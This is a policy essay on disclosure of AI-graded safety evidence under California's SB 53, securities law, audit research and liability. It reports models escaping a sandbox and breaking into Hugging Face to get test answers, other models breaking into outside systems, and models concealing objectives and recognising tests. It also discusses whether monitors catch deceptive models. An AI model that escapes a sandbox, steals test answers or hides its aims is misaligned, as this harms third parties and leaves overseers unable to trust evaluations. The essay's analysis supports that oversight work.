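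SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. As Zhu points out, a justification explains why the framework changed but need not list what changed. The silent rate was 60% in revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% afterwards. The sample is too small to determine the law's effect, but there is no sign that it helped.

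Zhu's study is itself an example of AI-produced evidence, because Claude models did most of the coding. Zhu is unusually open about this, naming the models and describing the human checks. Zhu individually reviewed 244 of the 710 rows and changed 60 codes, then spot-checked 45 of the remaining 466 and changed one, and later re-examined every row on which repeated runs disagreed. No other person coded independently.

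A reader can use these details to judge how far to trust each number. When two other Claude models coded a sample, they often disagreed with Zhu's codes about whether an account had fully or only partly announced a change, so the 64% is fairly uncertain. They agreed with Zhu's codes 94% of the time on whether the account had mentioned the change at all, so the 30% is more reliable. The reader can also see that Anthropic's models helped to grade Anthropic's own framework. The statement "We used AI tools with human oversight" would also have been true, but it would have revealed none of this.

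### How much a statement should change a reader's mind

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that the most consequential claims about AI safety are often the hardest to reproduce. An ordinary benchmark score usually comes with a test that others can run, but a statement that outside experts found that a model gave no dangerous help with weapons usually comes without the test procedure or the reason for the threshold. They propose that researchers submitting papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, should list each safety claim with what someone would need to check it. They also propose that a paper should not use a claim to justify a release if nobody can check it, even in confidence.

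Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence, shows why this matters. The question is how much more often the evidence turns up when a model is safe than when it isn't:

odds after = odds before × (share of safe models with the evidence ÷ share of unsafe models with the evidence)

Suppose a reader is 90% confident that a new model is safe, which is odds of 9 to 1. The system card states that the company "evaluated the model extensively and identified no unacceptable risks". If that sentence appears with 99% of safe models and 95% of unsafe ones, the odds rise to about 9.4 to 1, and the reader's confidence rises to about 90.4%. If the card instead reports a checked result that 80% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones would achieve, the odds rise to 36 to 1, or about 97.3%. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

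| Evidence (illustrative figures) | Safe models that have it | Unsafe models that have it | Confidence if it appears | Confidence if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard wording | 99% | 95% | 90.4% | 64.3% |
| Checked result | 80% | 20% | 97.3% | 69.2% |

Adding more boilerplate does not make up for the difference. Even if the standard sentences were independent of one another, it would take 34 of them to raise the reader's confidence as much as the one checked result, and in practice they all come from the same drafting habit.

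The last column is more surprising. Standard wording is almost no evidence of safety when it appears, but its absence should worry the reader a great deal, because in this example unsafe models lack it five times as often as safe ones. This fits with what Cohen and colleagues found in company filings, where the changes were the informative part. It also makes silent revisions more harmful to readers, since a deletion may be the most informative change in a document and the developer's summary may not mention it.

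### When a deceptive model would get the same system card

In 2025, a critic of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 described the extreme case of this problem, in which a company releases a deceptive model, mistakenly believing it has tested the model properly. The critic suggested that this company's system card would look much like Anthropic's. If so, a reader who was 90% confident in the model before reading the card should still be 90% confident afterward. The critic also suspected that Anthropic had run the same tests throughout training and adjusted the model until it passed, which would make passing even weaker evidence.

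Anthropic researchers who had worked on the card accepted part of this. They replied that the case for release rested on the model's limited capabilities, and that they had not meant the alignment chapter as proof of safety. They denied training the model hard against the alignment tests. They had also examined earlier versions, and thought a deceptive model would very probably have slipped up at some stage. But they did not claim their methods were fully robust to a model that was faking.

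The reply about earlier versions is sound but incomplete. If a deceptive model would probably have slipped up somewhere, a clean record across many versions is less likely for a deceptive model than for an honest one, so it should raise a reader's confidence. For readers to judge by how much, the card would have to report how often the tests catch deceptive models.

A developer can at least roughly estimate how often its AI search misses deception. For example, staff could plant 100 deceptive transcripts among the real ones and count how many the search finds. If it finds 80, the miss rate is 20%, which is one way to get the figure in the table. The true miss rate may well be higher, because a capable model could hide its deception better than the staff who wrote the planted examples, or behave well whenever it suspects a test. The objection is therefore strongest against a card that reports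 only clean results, and weaker against one that also reports what its tests fail to catch.

### Two ways to answer the example duty

Suppose that a new model has answered 10,000 hazardous chemistry questions and an AI system has graded the answers. The developer could fill in the four fields in either of these ways:

| Field | Boilerplate answer | Informative answer |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions that rested on AI-produced evidence | "AI tools supported parts of our comprehensive safety evaluation." | "One conclusion, that the model gives no useful help with chemical weapons, rested on an AI grader. It marked 9,600 of 10,000 answers as refusals, and chemists read the other 400." |
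| The model that produced the evidence | "We select state-of-the-art models suited to each task." | "The grader was the new model's immediate predecessor. The two share most of their training data." |
| How much humans checked, and the result | "Qualified experts review AI outputs as appropriate." | "Two chemists read 480 of the 9,600 supposed refusals, chosen at random. They found useful help in 6." |
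| The decision without the evidence | "AI-produced evidence was one of many factors in a holistic decision." | "We would have limited the release to 200 vetted customers until chemists had read a larger sample. The release committee recorded this on 28 May." |

A careful developer and a reckless one could both truthfully give the answers on the left. Those on the right let a reader estimate how often the model gave useful help. If 6 of the 480 sampled answers contained it, then about 120 of the 9,600 probably did, though the true number could plausibly be from about 45 to 260. A reader might well ask why the company released the model to everyone.

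A company that gives informative answers invites a hard question that a competitor can avoid by writing "as appropriate". If a rule only requires developers to "describe" their human checks, that competitor would comply. If it requires the number of items checked, how staff chose them and how many errors they found, missing figures would be obvious. A developer could still invent the figures if it expected nobody outside to check them.

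## Disclosure as legal and moral cover

A developer that admits how little it checked gives its critics evidence but may also protect itself. If the model later causes harm, the company can argue that it disclosed its weak evidence, and that anyone who used the model or bought the company's shares accepted the risk. Whether that defense succeeds depends on who is suing and under which law.

### Warnings and accepted risks

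American product law has long let sellers reduce their liability by warning buyers. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential 1965 summary of the law, a seller may assume that buyers will read a warning and follow it, and a product that is safe when they do is not defective. If a ladder labelled with a limit of 100 kilograms breaks under a man who weighs 140, the maker has a good defence, even if hardly anyone reads ladder labels.

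A related defence, assumption of risk, applies when someone understands a danger and voluntarily accepts it. In *Murphy v. Steeplechase Amusement* (1929), a young man broke his kneecap on a Coney Island ride called the Flopper, a moving belt that made riders fall. New York's highest court ruled against him because he had watched others fall before he stepped on.

Both defences have limits. The next Restatement, from 1998, does not let a company substitute a warning for a safer design it could reasonably have adopted. For example, the maker of a power saw can't leave off a cheap blade guard and use a warning label instead.

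Mandated warnings can give a company more protection than voluntary ones. Congress required health warnings on cigarette packets from 1966, presenting the rule as protection for smokers, and barred states from adding their own requirements. The rule became one of the industry's best defences. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court held that it prevented smokers from suing over the lack of stronger warnings in later cigarette advertising, though they could still sue for deliberate fraud.

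An essay in The Regulatory Review argues that the real problem with disclosure is that the law lets companies use it to escape liability for defective products and unfair terms. Ben-Shahar and Schneider instead blame disclosure itself for leaving people worse off. The essay agrees with them that a disclosure alone should not have legal consequences.

For AI, how much cover disclosure provides depends largely on who is harmed. If a bank reads that nobody measured the grader's error rate and buys access anyway, it has a weak complaint about anything the grader missed. People who lose power after an AI-assisted attack on the grid never saw the disclosure or chose the risk, so neither defence applies to their claims. The example duty does not affect those claims unless legislators add a clause like the one in the cigarette law.

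### The safe harbour for predictions

Warnings give companies the most legal protection against investors. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 contains a safe harbour that can protect companies already listed on a stock exchange from liability for forward-looking statements, such as forecasts and plans. Investors who sue over such a statement lose if the company labelled it as forward-looking and attached "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could change the outcome. They also lose if they cannot prove that the company actually knew the statement was false.

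Several federal appeals courts treat the safe harbour's conditions as alternatives, so a good enough warning is sufficient whatever the executives privately knew. The safe harbour applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still act.

The warning must be specific to count as meaningful, and it must not present something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2018, Google staff discovered that a software fault had exposed the data of Google+ users for about three years. In its next quarterly reports, Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors, which already included a general warning about privacy failures, had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to proceed with their claim that this was misleading.

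The safe harbour would not cover "We judge this model safe", which is a statement about the present, but it could cover a forecast such as "We expect no serious misuse of this model over the next year". A company that added "this forecast rests on an AI grader whose error rate we have not measured" would be giving the kind of specific warning that courts look for. A candid entry under the example duty could therefore also protect the company legally. That gives companies a reason to write informative entries, but not to measure the error rate, since the warning protects them either way.

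### An opinion implies something about its basis

*Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) has the opposite effect. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, wrote in a public share offering that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug companies, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued. They sued under Section 11 of the Securities Act, which makes a company liable for false or misleading statements in a share-offering document even if it did not mean to deceive. They alleged, among other things, that a company lawyer had warned that one contract carried a heightened risk of liability.

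The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But Justice Kagan, writing for the Court, added that an opinion can mislead by omitting facts about how the speaker formed it. An investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" will probably assume that the company consulted a lawyer. If it did not, or if its lawyers advised the opposite, the statement could mislead even if the executives believed it.

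The Court did not require companies to list every doubt. Investors know that people weigh competing facts before they form an opinion, so a company need not mention that one junior lawyer disagreed. Anyone who sues must identify particular facts about what the company did or did not investigate or know, which Kagan admitted is "no small task". To avoid liability for what it leaves out, a company can "divulge an opinion's basis, or else make clear the real tentativeness of its belief".

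Suppose a listed developer tells investors, "We judge this model safe," although nobody read any of the 9,600 supposed refusals in the chemistry test. A reasonable investor might assume that a safety judgment in a formal document came from people who had examined the evidence, or at least had tested the tool that did. If so, omitting that nobody read the answers is much like omitting that no lawyer was consulted. The case is stronger if staff had already found that the grader missed dangerous answers and said nothing.

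This argument has two difficulties. The first is that investors read an opinion in light of an industry's customs, as Kagan noted. In 2022 they might have been surprised to learn that one model had graded another. Once every developer uses models as graders, investors can hardly say they expected a person to do the grading, so the pressure to disclose AI grading weakens as reliance on it grows.

Courts also do not expect companies to report every criticism of their evidence. In *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), a drug company had told investors it was optimistic that its multiple sclerosis drug would be approved. It did not mention that the Food and Drug Administration had repeatedly expressed concern about the design of its trials, in which patients knew which treatment they were getting. The agency at first refused approval, and securities tied to the drug lost more than 60% of their value. A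 federal appeals court applied *Omnicare* and ruled for the company, partly because sophisticated investors know that regulators and drug companies argue about trial design. If an outside evaluator had doubts about an AI developer's grader, the developer could make a similar argument.

Safety claims are often opinions about probability. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the claim that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely" in the models covered. (A misaligned model pursues goals its developer did not intend.) The page also lists a section on limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes, and a section in which Claude reviews the assessment. Under *Omnicare*, publishing such material helps the company, because readers can see part of the basis for the opinion and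 how tentative it is.

A company can also revise an opinion without having misled anyone. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, about a letter Anthropic sent to Congress. The letter said that incidents in which Claude broke into outside systems were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from this explanation, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that it could have handled the matter better. *Omnicare* concerned a share offering, not a letter to Congress, but its reasoning would focus on what Anthropic had examined when it wrote the letter. The later change of mind would not settle whether the letter was misleading.

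### Silence is safer than a half-truth

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a company's silence about a rule that threatened its business. A Macquarie subsidiary stored heavy fuel oil. In 2016 the United Nations shipping agency adopted a rule that would sharply limit the sulphur in ships' fuel from 2020, threatening demand for that oil. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its filings. In 2018 it announced that customers were giving up storage space, and its shares fell by about 41%.

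Moab, an investor, argued that SEC regulations had required Macquarie to report the threat, so its silence was fraud. The Court unanimously disagreed. Rule 10b-5(b), part of the main anti-fraud rule, forbids false statements and half-truths, which mislead because of what they leave out. It does not forbid pure silence, even when another rule requires the company to speak. Justice Sotomayor gave the example of a child who has eaten a whole cake. He tells his parents a half-truth if he says that he had dessert, but not if he says nothing.

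The SEC can still punish a company that fails to report what its regulations require. Section 11 is also stricter, because it covers required facts that a company left out of a share-offering document.

The table applies both decisions to the chemistry test in which nobody read the 9,600 supposed refusals.

| What the developer tells investors | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the model's safety | No claim under Rule 10b-5(b) |
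| "We judge this model safe" | Possibly misleading, if investors would assume that people had checked the grader |
| "Our chemists reviewed the results and judge this model safe" | A much stronger claim, because the chemists read only the 400 flagged answers |
| "We judge this model safe, but an AI grader did most of the grading and we have not measured its error rate" | Probably safe for the company |

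A company advised only by a cautious lawyer would pick the first row or the last. Without a mandate, the first is easier. The example duty would remove that option, which may be its most useful legal effect, because every developer would then have to make a statement that could be wrong. But a company could still use wording so vague that courts would call it puffery, or general optimism that no reasonable investor would rely on.

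*Macquarie* also bars investors from suing under Rule 10b-5(b), a securities fraud rule, solely because a developer left the field for human checks blank. The state would have to enforce the disclosure duty itself.

### SB 53's ban on misleading statements

California already bans some false or misleading statements about AI risk, whether or not anyone buys shares. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a frontier developer breaks the law if it tells the public something materially false or misleading about the catastrophic risks its models pose, or about its handling of those risks. The ban also covers statements about how a developer implements its safety framework. It exempts statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances". Legislators added this exception late, and an analysis for the California Assembly lists it among amendments that narrowed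 the bill, together with a lower maximum penalty.

The exception has two parts, and a developer needs both. Good faith concerns what the company's people believed. Reasonableness concerns whether they had adequate grounds to believe it. Three developers might each publish the sentence "our tests found that this model gives no useful help with chemical weapons":

- One had chemists read 480 of the supposed refusals and found useful help in 6. It knows that the sentence is false, so it cannot claim good faith.
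- Another read 480 and found nothing. It has good faith and reasonable grounds, even if the model later proves dangerous.
- The last read none, because it trusted its grader. Its good faith is complete, and everything depends on whether the trust was reasonable.

The good-faith exception favors a developer that relied prematurely on AI safety judgment over one that checked it, because checking can destroy good faith, while a company that never checks can remain sincere indefinitely. The exception's reasonableness requirement is supposed to prevent this, but SB 53 gives courts little to measure reasonableness against. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* notes that the act does not define an adequate risk assessment or require any particular test. A company could argue that trusting an AI grader was reasonable because its competitors did the same. A court need not accept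 an industry's habits as reasonable, but it would have to find a better standard elsewhere.

The example duty would help a court here, because an entry stating that staff checked none of the 9,600 refusals would show at once that the company had no measurements to support its confidence. The entry would also make it hard for the company to make its tests sound more impressive elsewhere.

The ban may also discourage candour. A reader's comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that companies are safest if they never discuss catastrophic risk, even in interviews and blog posts. *Macquarie* creates the same incentive in securities law. The incentive is weaker in California because large developers must disclose some information, but they can still say nothing about their AI graders.

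### What Anthropic told investors

The frontier developer Anthropic had to describe its risks under the strictest of these rules when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC on 26 October. The filing offered shares to the public, so Section 11 applies to it. The 1995 safe harbour does not, because Congress excluded initial public offerings, but courts have developed a similar doctrine that protects forecasts accompanied by specific warnings. By late November Anthropic was a public company worth about $1 trillion, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Because it is now public, its later forecasts can qualify for the safe harbour.

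Anthropic's IPO filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, according to Ortutay (2026), *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. A chart in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, shows that they run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when it went public. Anthropic's risk factors alone are longer than the typical complete annual report in the study of company filings by Dyer and colleagues.

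Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". The company warned that if those models misbehave in internal use, they could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of future models. It also said that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

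This is a remarkable warning for a company to give prospective shareholders, and it goes well beyond boilerplate, since few other companies could truthfully write it. But the quoted warning omits the details that the example duty would require, which are the test, the model release decision, the error rate and the share of results that people checked. An investor learns that the measuring instrument may be getting worse, but not how bad it is now.

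Anthropic seems to have avoided Alphabet's mistake of presenting a past failure as a hypothetical one. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safeguards are incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, plays down the danger, and repeats a lot of standard text. But the passive voice is legally useful. By writing "Concerns have been raised", a company can tell investors about a risk without committing itself to a view of how large it is, so it gives no opinion that anyone could challenge under *Omnicare*.

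If Anthropic's shares fell after a safety failure that AI reviewers had missed, the company could point to its warning about safety research, which would weaken many investors' claims. The same warning might help someone injured by the failure. The legislature's finding on due care in AGORA's copy of SB 53 refers to "foreseeable risks", and a company that has described a risk to investors can hardly argue that nobody foresaw it.

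*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that regulators have used Anthropic's disclosures to scrutinise the company more closely than "less transparent competitors". If that is right, voluntary disclosure puts an honest company at a disadvantage, which a duty on every frontier developer to disclose would reduce.

Anthropic had to state on the cover of the document that the SEC had not approved the shares or checked the document's accuracy. Telling buyers otherwise would be a crime. A similar notice would suit the example duty, because without one a company could claim that filing its form with a state agency was a sign that the agency was satisfied.

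### Whether naming a hard judgment reduces blame

Judges apply these doctrines, but in America juries often decide who was at fault. The best evidence on how disclosure affects juries comes from auditing. Since 2019, auditors of large American companies have had to name critical audit matters in their reports. These are the parts of an audit that involved especially challenging, subjective or complex judgment, such as checking the value of assets that nobody trades. The auditor must say why the matter was hard and how the audit dealt with it. An entry under the example duty is similar because it also shows where the basis for a conclusion is uncertain.

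Brasel, Doxey and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Disclosure Preceding Negative Outcomes*, asked mock jurors to judge an auditor who had failed to detect a fraud. Jurors blamed the auditor less if the audit report had named the relevant matter in advance, because they thought the investor who sued could have seen the problem coming. This effect appeared only when the misstatement would otherwise have been hard to foresee. Naming an unrelated matter did not reduce blame compared with the old style of report, which had no section on critical matters, but it did compared with a report stating that there were no critical matters.

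That last result gives auditors a reason to name something harmless rather than risk being faulted for a clean report. It also gives developers another reason to overstate AI involvement.

Kachelmeier, Rimkus and colleagues (2020), in *The Forewarning Effect of Critical Audit Matter Disclosures Involving Measurement Uncertainty*, found that people who had read that an uncertain estimate was a critical audit matter had less confidence in it beforehand. They also held the auditor less responsible when the estimate turned out to be wrong. The disclosure benefited the auditor as well as readers, who had been given a reason to be careful.

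Other experiments, reported in *The Effects of Critical Audit Matter Paragraphs and Accounting Standard Precision on Auditor Liability* (Gimbar, Hansen and Ozlanski, 2016), found instead that naming a critical matter could increase an auditor's liability when the accounting rule was precise. A precise rule normally protects an auditor who followed it, and the disclosure weakened that protection. AI safety testing has few precise rules, so the experiments that found less blame are probably the better guide. Even so, jurors might well be angrier to read that a company checked none of its 9,600 refusals than that an asset was hard to value, because the company left work undone, whereas nobody could have removed the difficulty of valuing the asset.

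Reduced blame would matter less if disclosure also made managers more careful, but the findings on that are mixed. *Do Key Audit Matters Impact Financial Reporting Behavior?* (Gold, Heilmann and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which participants acting as managers made less aggressive accounting choices when they expected the auditor's report to include a section on key audit matters.

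Two teams studied a similar rule that Britain introduced in 2013. Reid, Carcello and colleagues (2019) found signs that financial reporting improved after the rule, including fewer companies that only just met analysts' forecasts. Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2018) found no clear change in audit quality. In the United States, Burke, Hoitash and colleagues (2023) found little sign that investors learned anything new, but companies did rewrite the footnotes that auditors had referred to. Managers evidently noticed the disclosures, but it is less clear that they changed anything except the wording of those footnotes.

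An outside auditor writes the entry on a critical audit matter, and the company's managers cannot simply delete it. Under the example duty, the developer would write its own disclosure, so any effect on its managers is likely to be smaller.

### Advisers who confess a conflict

Disclosure can also change how people feel about what they are doing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Some participants estimated the value of each jar after a brief look from a distance. Others, acting as advisers, could examine the jar closely before suggesting a value. The researchers paid some advisers more when the estimate was accurate and others more when it was too high. In one version of the experiment, they told the estimator when the adviser would earn more from a high estimate.

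Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with a hidden conflict of interest suggested about $20, and those whose conflict was disclosed to the estimator suggested about $24. Disclosure did make estimators more suspicious, and they guessed about $6 below the advice instead of about $3 below. But the extra $3 they subtracted did not make up for the extra $4 of exaggeration, so disclosure left estimators with less accurate guesses and advisers with more money.

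Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount what they say. They may also feel freer to exaggerate, since the other person has been warned and can look after themselves. Psychologists call this second effect moral licensing.

A safety team at an AI developer might expect regulators to distrust AI-graded tests and describe the results more confidently to compensate. A manager who has approved the sentence "an AI system did most of the grading" might feel that the company has been honest and owes the public no further checks.

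Sah and Loewenstein (2014) replied to this pessimism in *Nothing to Declare*. Advisers in the coin experiment could not avoid their conflict of interest, but in three new experiments with real money, advisers could choose whether to accept one. Those who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to turn it down, and their advice was then less biased. People dislike admitting to a conflict they could have avoided, and a doctor who must tell patients about payments from a drug company can stop taking them.

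### What a developer can and cannot avoid

A frontier developer cannot easily stop using AI in its safety work. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites METR's estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress, though METR stressed how uncertain this was. A company that gave up AI assistance would fall behind, and its staff could not read what its models produce.

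After the break-ins of 2026, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). At ten minutes per transcript, 100 people each working 2,000 hours a year would need almost eight years to read them all.

A developer that discloses only the fact that it used AI therefore resembles the advisers with the coin jars. It will use AI anyway, and everyone in the industry will make the same disclosure. The first field of the example duty, which covers the conclusions that rested on AI-produced evidence, is therefore the most likely to become a formality that eases consciences without changing anything.

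But a developer that has to rely on AI safety judgment can still avoid doing so prematurely. It can pick a grader from another company, or at least one that is not the new model's immediate predecessor. It can also have staff read a random sample of the transcripts the AI system passed. Reading 300 transcripts at ten minutes each takes 50 hours, a little over a week's work for one person. The developer resembles the advisers in *Nothing to Declare* here, because it can easily avoid an embarrassing disclosure by doing this work first.

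The developer still has a commercial conflict of interest, because it profits from a release and judges its own evidence. It can end that conflict only by handing the judgment to someone else. A sample of 300 transcripts doesn't remove the conflict, and a company under enough pressure may prefer to publish a zero and rely on the admission for cover.

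## Accountability after the fact

A developer that publishes a zero may gain some legal protection, but it also creates a record. If its model later causes harm, an investigator can compare that record with the company's internal files and see what the company knew when it went ahead.

### The case for a dated record

After a serious failure, people disagree about what the company knew. Its managers may remember doing more checking than they did, while outsiders who know the outcome tend to think the danger was obvious. A dated entry settles much of this disagreement, because a company that wrote in May that nobody had read the chemistry test's 9,600 supposed refusals can't claim in December that its chemists had. The entry also protects a careful developer, which can cite the 480 refusals its chemists read as grounds for its confidence.

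Low readership matters much less for accountability after the fact, because one prosecutor with a subpoena can read the entry a year later, with plenty of time and a strong motive. The prosecutor can also check the fourth field, which states what the company would have decided without the AI-produced evidence, against the minutes of the release meeting.

A false entry is also easier to prove than a bad test. A prosecutor needs only the entry and the log to show that a company lied about reading 480 answers. Showing that the company tested its model badly requires establishing what good testing would have been, which SB 53 doesn't define.

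Records can also help lawmakers. Ziosi and colleagues, who value SB 53 for the evidence it generates, describe a dilemma in which early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones leave the public exposed. After several failures, lawmakers could read entries from several developers to learn which kinds of AI grader failed and how much checking came before each failure.

### From statement to consequence

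For any of this to happen, the developer has to file a statement, something has to go wrong, someone has to compare the statement with the facts, and a consequence has to follow. Each step can fail. The statement may be too vague to contradict. The harm may go unnoticed, or nobody may connect it to the model. Those who could compare the statement with the facts may lack access to the developer's records, and the penalty may be trivial.

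Suppose a grader's mistake leads to harm. There might be an 80% chance that someone notices and connects the harm to the model, a 50% chance that an investigator then obtains the company's records, and a 50% chance that those records show how heavily the company relied on the grader. The chance of tracing the harm to that reliance is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%.

A truthful entry under the example duty would raise the last figure to almost 100%. It might also raise the middle one to 75%, because the investigator would know which records to ask for. The overall chance would then be 60%. No form could raise it above 80%, because a form doesn't help anyone notice the harm.

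### When later accountability deters

The prospect of an investigation can also influence the developer beforehand. A developer that cares only about money would delay a release to check its AI-produced evidence if

p × d × L + R > C

Here p is the chance that the AI system's safety conclusion is harmfully wrong, and d is the chance that someone later traces the harm to the company's reliance on it. L is the company's loss if that happens, R is the immediate loss from disclosing the reliance, and C is the loss from delay.

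In an illustrative example, p is 2%, L is $500 million, C is $20 million, and R is zero so that only later accountability counts. The example duty raises d from 20% to 60%, which triples the expected loss from $2 million to $6 million. Delay would still cost more than three times as much, so the company releases the model on schedule.

| Chance of tracing the reliance (d) | Expected loss if L is $500 million | L needed to justify a $20 million delay |
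|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2 million | $5 billion |
| 60% | $6 million | About $1.67 billion |
| 100% | $10 million | $1 billion |

SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. If the chance of tracing is 60%, L would have to be more than 1,600 times that amount. The fine alone adds an expected cost of $12,000, which is less than the company might spend to have a lawyer review the entry.

The duty would still change decisions about short delays, which in this example are those that cost between $2 million and $6 million. If a three-week delay costs $20 million and the cost builds up evenly, $6 million pays for about six days. In that time a small team could read a random sample of 300 transcripts, but could not build a better grader.

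The real effect could be weaker for two reasons. The calculation assumes that a delay removes the whole risk, but checks can miss errors. If they caught only 80% of harmful errors, the necessary L would rise to about $2.1 billion. Although disclosure can increase d, it can also reduce L because investors who read a warning have a weaker claim. If the warning cut L from $500 million to $150 million, the expected loss would be $1.8 million, slightly less than with no disclosure.

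On the other hand, fines are only part of L. Lawsuits, lost contracts and a fall in the share price can cost far more. For a company worth $1 trillion, a fall of less than 0.2% in the share price amounts to $1.67 billion. But such a company might well lose more than $20 million from a three-week delay, and the L needed to deter it rises in proportion to that loss.

### Harms larger than the company can pay

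The economist Steven Shavell analysed a further problem in the 1980s. A company that causes more harm than it can pay for loses only what it has, so it takes precautions as if the harm were no larger than its assets.

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $200 billion of harm, investigators have a 60% chance of tracing the developer's reliance on AI safety judgment, and the developer can pay at most $20 billion. If the developer had to pay in full, its expected loss would be $120 million, and it would accept a delay costing $20 million. Since it can pay only a tenth of the harm, its expected loss is $12 million and it goes ahead without the delay. A perfect record would not change the decision, because even if investigators were certain to trace the reliance, the expected loss would only equal the cost of delay.

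SB 53 is meant for catastrophic harm, and its definition of catastrophic risk has no upper limit. The largest developers could pay for an accident near the law's $1 billion threshold, but nobody could pay for an engineered pandemic. The managers who approved the model's release would personally lose even less than the company. Shavell regarded this as a reason to regulate safety directly when potential harms are very large, instead of relying on lawsuits afterwards.

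Compulsory insurance is another possible remedy, because an insurer with more money than the developer would have its own reason to demand checks. But the insurer must be able to tell careful developers from careless ones. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that insurers have no trusted independent basis for judging catastrophic AI risk. The example duty would give insurers part of what they need, since they could base premiums partly on the share of gradings that humans checked and the errors those humans found. Insurers would still want someone other than the developer to verify the figures.

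### SB 53's first year

Only the California attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, and no fine appears to have become public in the law's first eleven months. In February, however, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's safety framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk. The watchdog said OpenAI had classed the model as high-risk but did not seem to have put the safeguards in place.

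OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, though Fortune reports that the company called its own wording "ambiguous". OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk was combined with long-range autonomy. The Midas Project thought OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

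The next accusation was harder to blame on wording. In May, OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires. In it, OpenAI promised to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had assigned no tiers to the models it released in June, July and September. The Midas Project, a watchdog, alleged at least three violations during the year. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied and pointed to tests under an older internal framework, which, according to the watchdog, does not cover loss of control.

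OpenAI's promise was specific enough that an outsider could check it against the company's system cards, where a missing tier is obvious. Three violations would cost at most $3 million, however, and only if the attorney general sued and won.

Companies can also avoid contradictions by promising less. Nathan Calvin complains, in remarks Mowshowitz reproduces, that Anthropic wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, which has no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei defended the new framework as necessary for flexibility. A developer that keeps its ambitious promises in one document and its legal ones in another has less to fear when people compare its promises with its conduct.

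### Why the law missed the first AI break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment for tests, by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed break-ins by their own models.

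None of this triggered SB 53. The law requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident, according to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight (2025). Two involve death or injury, one from tampering with or stealing a model and the other from loss of control. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth is a model deceptively bypassing its developer's controls outside of testing, in a way that significantly increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face incident caused no deaths and happened while the models were being tested.

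Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says Governor Gavin Newsom made a mistake in vetoing Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, and signing SB 53 instead. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the law gave up safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them.

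OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that the company wants the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defines these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would have covered the Hugging Face hack, but it would not cover a grader that wrongly passed thousands of dangerous answers.

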